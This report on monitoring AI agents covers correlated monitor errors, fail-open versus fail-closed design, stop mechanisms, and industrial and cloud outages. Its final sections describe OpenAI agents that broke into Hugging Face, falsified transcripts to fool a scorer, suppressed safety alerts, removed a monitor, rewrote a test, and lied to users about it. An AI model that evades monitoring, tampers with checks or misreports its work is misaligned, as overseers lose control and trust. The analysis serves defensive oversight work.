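
### The price of shared errors

If two monitors each miss an attack with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that both miss it is p², or 1% when p is 10%.

The correlation ρ measures how far their errors tend to coincide. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two monitors always miss the same attacks. By definition, ρ is the difference between the actual probability that both miss and p², divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging this gives:

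probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second monitor then reduces misses by 45% instead of 90%. When one monitor misses an attack, the other also misses it 55% of the time. The correlation can also be slightly negative, as with GhostBuster and the antivirus scanner. In this example, ρ = −0.11 would mean the monitors never miss the same attack.

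These figures apply if an alarm from either monitor counts as a detection. Under this rule, a false alarm from either monitor also counts. The table is based on two assumptions: each monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, and false alarms have the same correlation as misses.

| Rule | Attacks missed if errors are independent | Attacks missed at correlation 0.5 | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms at correlation 0.5 |
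|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor only | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Alarm if either monitor objects | 1% | 5.5% | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Alarm only if both object | 19% | 14.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

For an agent that takes 100,000 harmless actions a day, adding an independent monitor and raising an alarm when either one flags an action increases daily false alarms from 1,000 to 1,990. An operator could also catch more attacks by making the original monitor more sensitive, which would also produce more false alarms. A fair test therefore compares the pair with a single monitor that raises the same number of false alarms.

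Errors can be correlated even if the monitors are unrelated, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard, and each monitor misses 73% of the hard attacks but only 3% of the easy ones. Each monitor then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if the monitors' misses are independent within each group, both miss 5.4% of all attacks, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.5.

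Adding a third monitor of this kind and taking a majority vote doesn't help much. The vote misses 8.4% of attacks, but would miss only 2.8% if the monitors' errors were independent. On the hard attacks it does worse than a single monitor, missing 82% instead of 73%, because two of the three have to catch an attack that each usually misses. Acting on an alarm from any of the three would reduce the misses to 3.9%, but would again cause more false alarms.

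An attacker who knows which attacks are hard to detect will use only those. Both monitors in the original pair then miss the same 53% of attacks, compared with 5.4% in a test with a normal mixture of attacks. Operators should therefore report the joint miss rate separately for each type of attack and focus on the type with the highest rate.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in full in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that analysed radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor, as part of a simplified anti-missile system. The students worked from the same specification but were told not to discuss the project with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each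 student.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates predict if failures are independent, and eight programs failed on two of those tests.

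The published table of shared failures shows that version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 tests that version 8, from Virginia, failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about 0.3 times. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59. Other pairs never failed together, so measuring the overlap before choosing which versions to combine would have been worthwhile.

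Some shared failures came from similar gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

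The experiment has limits. Most of the programmers were students with less than a year of work experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer's program also contained several shared faults. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, even though only the launch decision was a true output. Two programs that failed on the same test may also have given different wrong answers, which a voter would have detected.

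Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers responded that some of these critics had misdescribed their work. They had rejected the assumption of independence only for this particular problem, and had written that the method may be less reliable than that assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Their data supports this. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right on every test, although almost nobody could afford 27 versions in 1986. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the faults in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and reported the same excess of shared failures.

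The idea that failures are independent came from hardware, where it is often reasonable. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that parts which wear out physically tend to fail independently, so spare parts can make a machine much more reliable. This reasoning does not apply to design faults, which are present in a program from the beginning.

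Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for extremely reliable software. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 cases, independence would predict one joint failure in 100 million, and checking that would take an enormous number of tests. Current monitors for AI agents are far less reliable, so their independence is much easier to test. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, a test with 200 attacks, which an operator can run in a day, should produce about two joint misses if their errors are independent and 11 if the correlation is 0.5.

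### Language models make similar mistakes

Monitors based on language models may share errors because their developers train them on much the same public text, often with similar methods, and sometimes on each other's output. In 2025 two research groups measured how similar different models' mistakes are.

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has three wrong options, random choices among them would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also between larger and more accurate models from different companies. Buying the best model from each of two companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems.

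The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and is not the ρ in the formula above. A monitor that answers only "attack" or "no attack" has one way to miss an attack, so two monitors that miss it always agree. The relevant measure for such monitors is how often both are wrong, which depends on the particular monitors and attacks.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues proposed a measure of similarity between models that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were independent. Using this measure, they found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.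 More capable models may therefore not make better pairs of monitors, although these tests used general questions, not attacks by agents.

There is less evidence about monitors themselves. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* tested language models as monitors on 50 tasks in which an agent receives a harmful job split into harmless-looking steps. The best monitors were up to 86% accurate, but adding unrelated harmless steps made them much worse. Ensembles, in which several models judge the same steps, were among the remedies that fell short. One would expect this if disguised attacks are hard for all the models, but the study doesn't report the correlation between their errors.

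*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares monitors that differ more in how they work. Some are language models that read what the agent does, and sometimes the monitor and the agent are the same model. Another is a probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity. In BashArena, a set of tests for sabotage by AI agents, the probe caught more sabotage than any of the language-model monitors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This result doesn't show whether the probe catches the same attacks as the others. If it does, combining them adds little. To find out, researchers would have to publish how many attacks both monitors missed, as Knight and Leveson did for their programs. Most studies already have this data, because they run every monitor on the same steps.

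Until somebody publishes such figures, it seems wiser to give a second monitor different evidence than just a different model. If the agent hides a theft in a script, two language models that read only the tool calls will both lack the information to detect it, even if they were trained differently. A simple program that reads the host's network record could catch the theft because the disguise doesn't change that record. The two sources must be separate, though. GhostBuster failed to detect FU because the two views it compared depended on the same list.

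### 3D Guard-Layer and the systems called Janus

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes building a shadow monitor into hardware. The design is for AI chips in devices such as cars, drones and medical equipment, which can't always rely on a network connection. It adds a second layer of silicon above or below the main chip, or beside it on a shared base. This layer runs its own AI models, called shadow models, and reads heat, power and activity sensors in the main chip. In some versions, the shadow models also use cameras or other sensors that the main system doesn't use. If the shadow models detect an attack, they can take over the main system's decisions.

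The proposal divides the work among five software agents. One watches the system's behaviour, one watches the hardware, one runs the shadow models, one handles the switch to the backup, and one checks compliance with local regulations. Kurshan and colleagues estimate that the extra layer would add 3.75% to the cost of more expensive systems and close to 60% to the cost of the cheapest. Three of the four ways of attaching it need no additional vertical wiring through the main chip. In the fourth, the wiring would take up less than 0.5% of the chip's area.

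Kurshan and colleagues don't report building the chip or testing whether it detects attacks, and they don't estimate how often the shadow models would make the same mistakes as the main one. Separate sensors would help, for example if an attacker blinds one camera. But two models trained on similar pictures may both misread an altered road sign, and two layers in one package can overheat or lose power together. The takeover function also creates a new target, because an attacker who can trigger it at will can choose which model is in control. The layer is meant to receive information about new attacks from a cloud service, and that connection would need as much protection as any other update channel.

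"Shadow monitor agent" doesn't seem to be the name of any one system. The closest matches are OpenServ's Shadow Agents and the agent that runs the shadow models in 3D Guard-Layer. OpenServ claims in a product announcement that it spent nearly two years developing Shadow Agents and tested them on live traffic.

At least two unrelated systems are called Janus, and neither compares the findings of two monitors. *Teamwork Makes TEE Work* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes the older one, a hardware attestation scheme that uses both a manufacturer's key and tiny physical irregularities in each chip. These irregularities give each chip unique responses that even the manufacturer can't predict. Several parties can check the results through programs on a blockchain, so no single verifier has to be trusted. Zhang and colleagues' prototype took about 5 milliseconds per attestation on a server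 and 510 milliseconds on a small circuit board.

The newer system, described in *Janus* (Arslan, 2026), keeps records for AI agents that handle money. It must store each proposed action and the verdict on it in a signed hash chain before the action can take effect. Arslan built the system and tested it by killing the software 225 times at various moments. Checking a log of 100 million events took a little over four minutes.

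In another test, a language model reviewed loan applications and approved six loans above the permitted limit. The agent paid all six without Janus and none with it, because a simple fixed rule checked each declared amount against the limit. The rule and the model work very differently, so the model's errors of judgement didn't affect the rule, but both could still fail together when the declared amount was wrong. In two further runs, Arslan replaced the model's decisions with automatic approval. Janus again blocked every loan declared above the limit, but it paid loans whose declared amount was lower than the applicant's actual request, four in one run and three in the other.

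## What happens when a check fails

Janus could block a forbidden loan because it checked each request before any money moved. But a missed heartbeat, a failed attestation or a disagreement between monitors is often detected while the agent is already working, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to retry the check, switch to a backup monitor, restrict the agent's permissions, pause it, shut it down or call a person.

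### From the first alarm to a shutdown

Retrying makes sense after a missed heartbeat, because networks lose messages. The collector can send a fresh challenge instead of waiting for the next heartbeat. After a failed attestation, a retry helps only if the quote got lost or the verifier's list was out of date. Otherwise, a second quote would contain the same wrong measurement.

Retrying after a disagreement can be harmful if one of the monitors is a language model. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of approving an attack, independently on each run. If the software runs the model up to three times and accepts the first approval, the attack succeeds about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A refusal should stand until a person overrules it or new evidence shows it was wrong.

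A backup monitor can take over quickly if it has followed the task from the start. One that starts halfway through may have no record that the user withdrew an approval. It should get the earlier history from the collector, not from a monitor that has just failed attestation.

If no backup is ready, the operator can limit the agent to actions that are easy to undo. The coding agent might keep editing files in its virtual machine but lose access to the internet and the production database. The gateway and the database have to enforce these limits, because the agent may control its own settings.

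Pausing is more disruptive. The host suspends the virtual machine, which freezes every program in it and preserves the memory as evidence. The agent can later continue from the same point, although its network connections will probably have timed out. A shutdown is safer if an attacker may have altered the virtual machine, but it erases the memory, so the host should save a copy first.

The first response usually has to be automatic. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. People are more useful for finding the cause and deciding when to restart.

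| Alarm | First response | If the problem remains | Before normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed heartbeats | Send a challenge and hold irreversible actions | Switch to a backup monitor or pause the agent | Check what the agent did during the silence |
| Unknown measurement in an attestation | Stop accepting the monitor's verdicts and switch to a backup | Pause the agent and rebuild the monitor's server | Find out who changed the software |
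| Disagreement between monitors | Hold the disputed action | Ask a third monitor or a person | Find out which monitor was wrong, and why |

Stopping isn't safe for every system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The robot needs a planned sequence instead, such as lowering the load before it stops. Electricity supply is another exception. According to POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, US guidance from May 2026 calls for utilities under cyberattack to disconnect their control systems from outside networks and keep delivering power, for months if necessary.

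### A stop that the agent cannot refuse

The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, but this works only if the agent complies. A stop button in the agent's own program is little better if the agent can edit that program. The opinion piece *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a stop instruction does little if the agent can keep using its tools. The stopping mechanism, like the monitor, therefore has to be in a security domain separate from the agent's. In the coding-agent example, the host can suspend the virtual machine, the gateway can cut its network connection, and the services the agent uses can cancel its credentials.

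An operator may need all three. Suspending the virtual machine doesn't stop a job the agent has already started on a cloud service, or a second agent to which it has delegated work. Cancelling credentials can also take time to have an effect. Some services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If the operator cancels a one-hour token after ten minutes, such a service may keep accepting it for another 50 minutes.

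An attacker who controls the network may be able to block a stop command. A permission that expires unless it is renewed avoids this problem. For example, the gateway could let the agent's traffic through for 30 seconds at a time and renew the permission whenever it receives a valid heartbeat from the monitor. Blocking the heartbeats would then stop the agent's traffic, as with a watchdog timer.

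Operators can test all this with a drill. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests giving an agent several harmless simulated changes and withdrawing its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued changes stopped, the credentials no longer work and any delegated tasks ended. A dashboard that shows the agent as stopped is not enough, because it may show only that somebody pressed the stop button.

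### Fail-open and fail-closed

A fail-open system lets the agent continue when its monitor is unavailable, while a fail-closed system stops it. Failing closed requires a component that can hold an action until the monitor's verdict arrives. As *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* explains, a verdict that arrives after the agent has acted can lead to repairs but can't prevent the action.

The choice depends on what an interruption costs. As an illustration, suppose a monitor is unavailable 20 times a year, for half an hour each time. Stopping the agent during an outage costs $400 an hour in lost work. Letting it continue carries a 1 in 1,000 chance per outage of $500,000 in damage that the monitor would have prevented. Restricting the agent's permissions halves the lost work and limits the damage to $20,000.

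| Policy | Lost work per outage | Expected damage per outage | Yearly cost if all outages are accidents | Yearly cost if 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | $0 | $500 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Restricted permissions | $100 | $20 | $2,400 | $6,400 |
| Fail-closed | $200 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

If all outages are accidents, restricting the system's permissions costs the least. Stopping the system when a check fails (fail-closed) has a lower expected cost than letting it continue (fail-open) if the chance of damage is above 1 in 2,500. This threshold is the $200 of work lost by stopping divided by the $500,000 the damage would cost.

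The last column assumes that an attacker deliberately causes one outage in 100 and always succeeds in doing the damage. Fail-open then leads to by far the largest losses, because the attacker chooses when the monitor is missing. Fail-open also gives the agent a reason to silence a monitor that keeps it from finishing a task, whereas under fail-closed, silencing the monitor stops the task too.

The example leaves out damage from the stop itself. If each stop had a 1% chance of ruining a database migration at a cost of $30,000, fail-closed would cost an average of $500 per outage, the same as fail-open when all outages are accidental. Because the table uses averages, a company that can't survive a $500,000 loss should give that loss more weight than the table does.

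Failing closed also lets anyone who can interrupt the monitor stop the service. An attacker can do this without access to the agent, by overloading the monitor or cutting its network link. At $400 an hour, a week-long interruption would cost $67,200. A second monitor on a separate link makes this harder, provided the agent may continue while either one is working.

An attacker may not need to interrupt the monitor to stop the agent's work. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* describes monitors that remain in a state of violation after a single forbidden request. If the system blocks everything in that state, it also refuses later valid requests. An attacker could therefore halt the whole job by planting an instruction on a web page that gets the agent to make one forbidden request. Resetting the monitor after every refusal isn't safe, because doing so may erase the record of approvals and withdrawals.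 It is better to judge each new request against the full history and keep the earlier violation in the log.

False alarms do similar damage without an attacker. In the earlier example with 1,000 monitors, a strict fail-closed policy would turn about 3,100 false alarms a year into stoppages. Staff under pressure will tend to ignore the alarms, lengthen the timeout or switch the check off. Someone may also bypass the check for an hour of maintenance and forget to restore it. Companies do leave protection switched on without letting it block anything, as Cisco Talos found with security products in audit-only mode.

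An operator can make a bypass expire after a few hours, require a second person to approve it and count how often people use it. A high count suggests that the check needs repair. If the operator only forbids bypasses, staff will probably find less visible ways around the check.

### TRITON: a safe shutdown that people misread

Industrial plants have used fail-closed monitors for decades. One kind, the safety instrumented system, is a set of controllers that shuts down a process when, for example, the pressure gets dangerously high. It is separate from the computers that normally run the plant, so it should still work when they fail. In 2017, attackers used malware now known as TRITON to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were Triconex models made by Schneider Electric.

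MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that the attackers had been in the company's office network since 2014. They moved from there into the plant's network, most likely through a badly configured firewall. They took over an engineering workstation, a Windows computer that could program the safety controllers. Connecting the controllers to a networked workstation is convenient for engineers, but it meant that the safety system was no longer fully separate.

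The remaining barrier was a physical key switch on each controller, which blocks changes to the controller's program when set to "run". No software can turn the key, so the switch was outside the attackers' reach. But it was in the "program" position during the attack, which allowed changes. Schneider Electric also found that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware to gain deeper access.

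A Triconex controller runs the same program on three processors and compares them. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, reported in December 2017 that the program code on the redundant processors failed a validation check. Some of the controllers then entered a safe state and shut down the process, which prompted the plant's owner to investigate.

The attackers probably didn't intend the shutdown. FireEye pointed out that they could have shut the process down at any time, but instead tried several times to install working code. It concluded that they were trying to gain the ability to cause physical damage. With the safety controllers disabled, tampering with the plant's ordinary controls could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

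A shutdown in August 2017 led to the investigation. The plant had also shut down in June, but according to MIT Technology Review, people mistook that for a mechanical fault. The plant restarted with the attackers still in its systems, and they had about two more months to improve their malware. A US indictment made public in 2022 attributes both shutdowns to a fault that the malware caused.

The fail-closed design therefore worked twice, but nobody identified the real cause after the first shutdown. The comparison between processors is mainly meant to catch faults, and an attacker who loaded the same valid code onto all three might well have passed it. After an unexplained shutdown, engineers should compare the controller's program with a copy stored elsewhere before they restart the plant. They should attribute the shutdown to a mechanical fault only if they have evidence of one, even if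 they have found no other cause.

Schneider Electric has since advised operators to monitor the key switch too, by displaying an alarm whenever the key is in the program position, and to keep workstations used to program safety controllers off other networks.

### When the monitoring software causes the outage

A monitor with deep access can do as much damage by accident as an attacker could on purpose. CrowdStrike's Falcon is endpoint security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out new detection rules that made Windows crash. Microsoft estimated that the crashes affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* recounts that the outage disrupted airlines, banks and retailers.

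CrowdStrike traced the crash to rules that referred to 21 input values when the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read a value that wasn't there. Earlier rules of this type had accepted anything in the 21st position, which had hidden the mistake since March. Because the software ran in the kernel, the error crashed the whole machine instead of just the program.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they started and couldn't download the correction. Someone had to start each of those in recovery mode and delete the faulty file. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

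Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but CrowdStrike sent detection rules to all of them at once. Vendors release rules quickly because a new attack may spread within hours, but even a short staged release would have helped. If the rules had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and their missing heartbeats would have revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its rules and given customers more control over when they receive them.

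OpenAI's outage on 11 December 2024 shows why the first stage also has to resemble the rest. The company was installing a new service to collect telemetry from Kubernetes, the software that manages its clusters of servers. According to OpenAI, the service made every server in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, which coordinates the cluster. Each request needed more resources in a larger cluster.

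The total load therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of servers. A cluster with 5,000 servers would put about 10,000 times as much load on its control plane as one with 50. OpenAI had tested the service on a staging cluster and found no problem, because the service affected only clusters above a certain size. Before the rollout, OpenAI had also checked how much processor time and memory the service used, but the danger came from its requests to the control plane.

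OpenAI's programs rely on the control plane to look up each other's addresses. Stored copies of those addresses kept the programs running for a while, so the rollout continued after the damage had begun. Each stage of an update must therefore last longer than the time stored data can hide a failure.

Engineers identified the cause within minutes but couldn't remove the service, because that required the control plane, which the service had disabled. They had to reduce the load and add capacity until they could reach the control plane again. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were degraded or unavailable for more than four hours. OpenAI's planned remedies included an emergency route to the control plane that works under heavy load.

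Both outages strengthen the case for running the monitor outside the machine it watches, because a crash in the monitor then doesn't directly bring the machine down. But in a fail-closed system, a faulty update to all the monitors would still stop all the agents. The operator should update a few monitors first and halt the rollout automatically if their heartbeats disappear or their test events fail. Updating the shadow monitor on a different day also helps keep a bad release from disabling both monitors at once.

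### The US practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) released on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that only use such agents may also apply it. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.

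Operators should have a written policy for responding to defined scenarios and infrastructure that enforces it automatically. They should also build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. The Vanguard USA reports that shutdown policies should cover monitor outages and tampering, as well as unintended activity and failed controls. An operator can therefore stop an agent because its monitor has gone silent, even if the agent has done nothing visibly wrong.

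The practices also cover the monitors. According to the National Law Review, agents should be unable to access or interfere with monitoring processes and logs. Operators should test their monitors by attacking them, and assume that an agent's output may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the guidance cautions against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems.

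Both people and AI systems need to test controls before use. The agencies advise against AI testers where an action outside the test's scope could harm critical systems. This limit is sensible because an agent looking for ways around a control may find one that works.

After an incident, the operator should automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. The National Law Review lists several checks to make before a restart. The operator rebuilds the system from verified copies and confirms that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. It then checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. A replay is a good minimum, but it tests only one sequence of actions, and an agent given the same task again may act differently. The operator also records the remaining risk,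 and senior leadership has to be satisfied with it before work resumes.

Incidents during training need extra care, because the model is still learning from what happens. Under the practices, recovery should not reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For instance, a model that loses reward only when a monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor.

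The definition of an incident covers only uninstructed actions, and it treats an action as instructed if it results from a malicious prompt or a deliberately planted backdoor. TechRadar's opinion piece criticises this exclusion. If an agent shut down its monitor because it followed instructions on a web page, the shutdown might not count as an incident. An operator can avoid this problem by basing the response on the monitor's silence rather than on its cause, which is often unknown at first.

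In a statement on 20 October, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and expects their definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

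## How AI developers' monitors have performed

AI developers have published much more about how they monitor their own agents since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Nearly all this evidence comes from the developers themselves, and most of it describes single incidents, so it shows how monitors failed or worked in particular cases but not how often they do either.

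### The alarms before the Hugging Face breach

In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments, which it expected to keep the agents off the internet. It left some safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the agents ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they take effect.

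OpenAI had another kind of monitor, which reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but had used it mainly for internal coding, not for research. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors for misalignment, or behaviour the developer did not intend, were not active in these evaluations.

That left ordinary security tools and the staff's own observations, which provided several warnings.

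| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Not reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a server that supplied the agents with software packages | OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled credentials and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
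| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving access rights | OpenAI investigated and found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert on 19 July was set off by agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating that attack, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

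The security tools had therefore detected the problem two weeks before the breach, and the main failure was in the response. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. On 5 July, they found that somebody had gained administrator control of that server. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident response leaders didn't realise how important the message board was, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Staff at the Saudi petrochemical plant had likewise resumed work after the first shutdown without finding its real cause.

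### Falsified transcripts

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. Those parts show a different tool call from the one the agent ran, or a result that the tool never produced. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI wasn't using one.

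The true share may be higher than 7%, because the automated search missed at least one falsified transcript that the investigators knew about. They also couldn't rule out subtler falsification, which would leave little evidence. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They didn't catch it lying about what it read, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

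OpenAI's report states that none of the manipulation attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to differ from the account by Wijk and colleagues. The investigators worked from what they believed to be the authoritative transcripts, and these contained false entries. The two accounts conflict if OpenAI's graders and monitors read the same transcripts.

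They are compatible if the graders and monitors use a separate record that the agents couldn't influence, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system had written it. Wijk and colleagues likewise found no successful change of that kind up to 13 July, the end of their investigation period. Neither report settles the question, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

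The last interpretation would not be very reassuring, because even a tamper-evident log can preserve a false entry. A monitor that read these transcripts would need another source, such as the host's own record of which commands ran.

### Two agents that weakened monitoring in October

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened misalignment monitoring during ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

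In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in the workplace chat app Slack. The agent was not allowed to post there while it searched. When a monitor in the software it was working on stalled, the agent first decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a second agent to which it had given part of the job, agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The subagent emptied the recipient lists and allowed results to be saved only if the alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

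In the second case, which came to light on 6 October, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, which had no monitor. Both then took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor's presence with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether Astra had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not.

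News reports differ on whose monitor the agent removed. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) says the agent removed its own. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that an agent migrating a program "removed its monitoring integration", where "its" could mean the agent's or the program's. But OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams wrote that Astra had removed the integration "from the user's code", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The monitor therefore belonged to the program the agent was changing and did not watch the agent itself.

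OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring turned off. According to Help Net Security, the agent itself was still monitored, but the software it launched was not. This is less alarming than an agent blinding its own monitor, but if the launched software can run another agent, that second agent can act unmonitored.

In the first case, a test event would have revealed the problem, provided the operator checked that the alarm reached a person. An ordinary heartbeat would not have, because the monitor was still running. In the second case, a collector with its own list of required monitors could have detected that one was missing. The program's own test gave no protection, because the agent could rewrite it.

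OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI already required auto-review for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. In August, the company had reported that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face transcripts, based on preliminary tests. The October cases suggest auto-review is less reliable when an agent makes a routine-looking code change and has a plausible reason for it.

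OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that monitoring is adequate, for each type of workload, and to terminate workloads that don't meet this requirement. The planned requirement is the stronger measure if the infrastructure enforces it, because it doesn't rely on one model to detect a bad justification from another.

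OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The agents may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have a particular tendency to evade it. The company plans to investigate by running paired evaluations, rerunning agents from the same point, and examining the models' internal activity. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* points out that both models were already available to the public.

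### OpenAI's four-layer system

On 29 October, OpenAI described the monitoring system it had expanded after the Hugging Face incident. The system has four layers, which use more computing power as a case becomes more suspicious, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

The first layer uses probes to check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. It also forwards for review a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as harmless. If the probes always miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, and each instance has an independent 5% chance of selection, OpenAI would need about 14 instances for an even chance of reviewing at least one. The sample is therefore more useful for finding blind spots over time than for stopping a particular incident.

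Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer, as does reinforcement learning of the most advanced models (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks). In the second layer, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls. For these two activities, it does so at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

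If this reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the available history and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigator for security, which looks for cases that need intervention, and another for alignment, which looks for behaviour worth studying.

The last layer, which applies to sensitive workloads, compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, including network logs and other telemetry. For example, a network log could show that a request left the isolated environment even if the agent wrote that it had failed. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. The comparison seems to happen only after an earlier layer has flagged a case, so it would not catch a well-disguised action that the reviewer had already passed.

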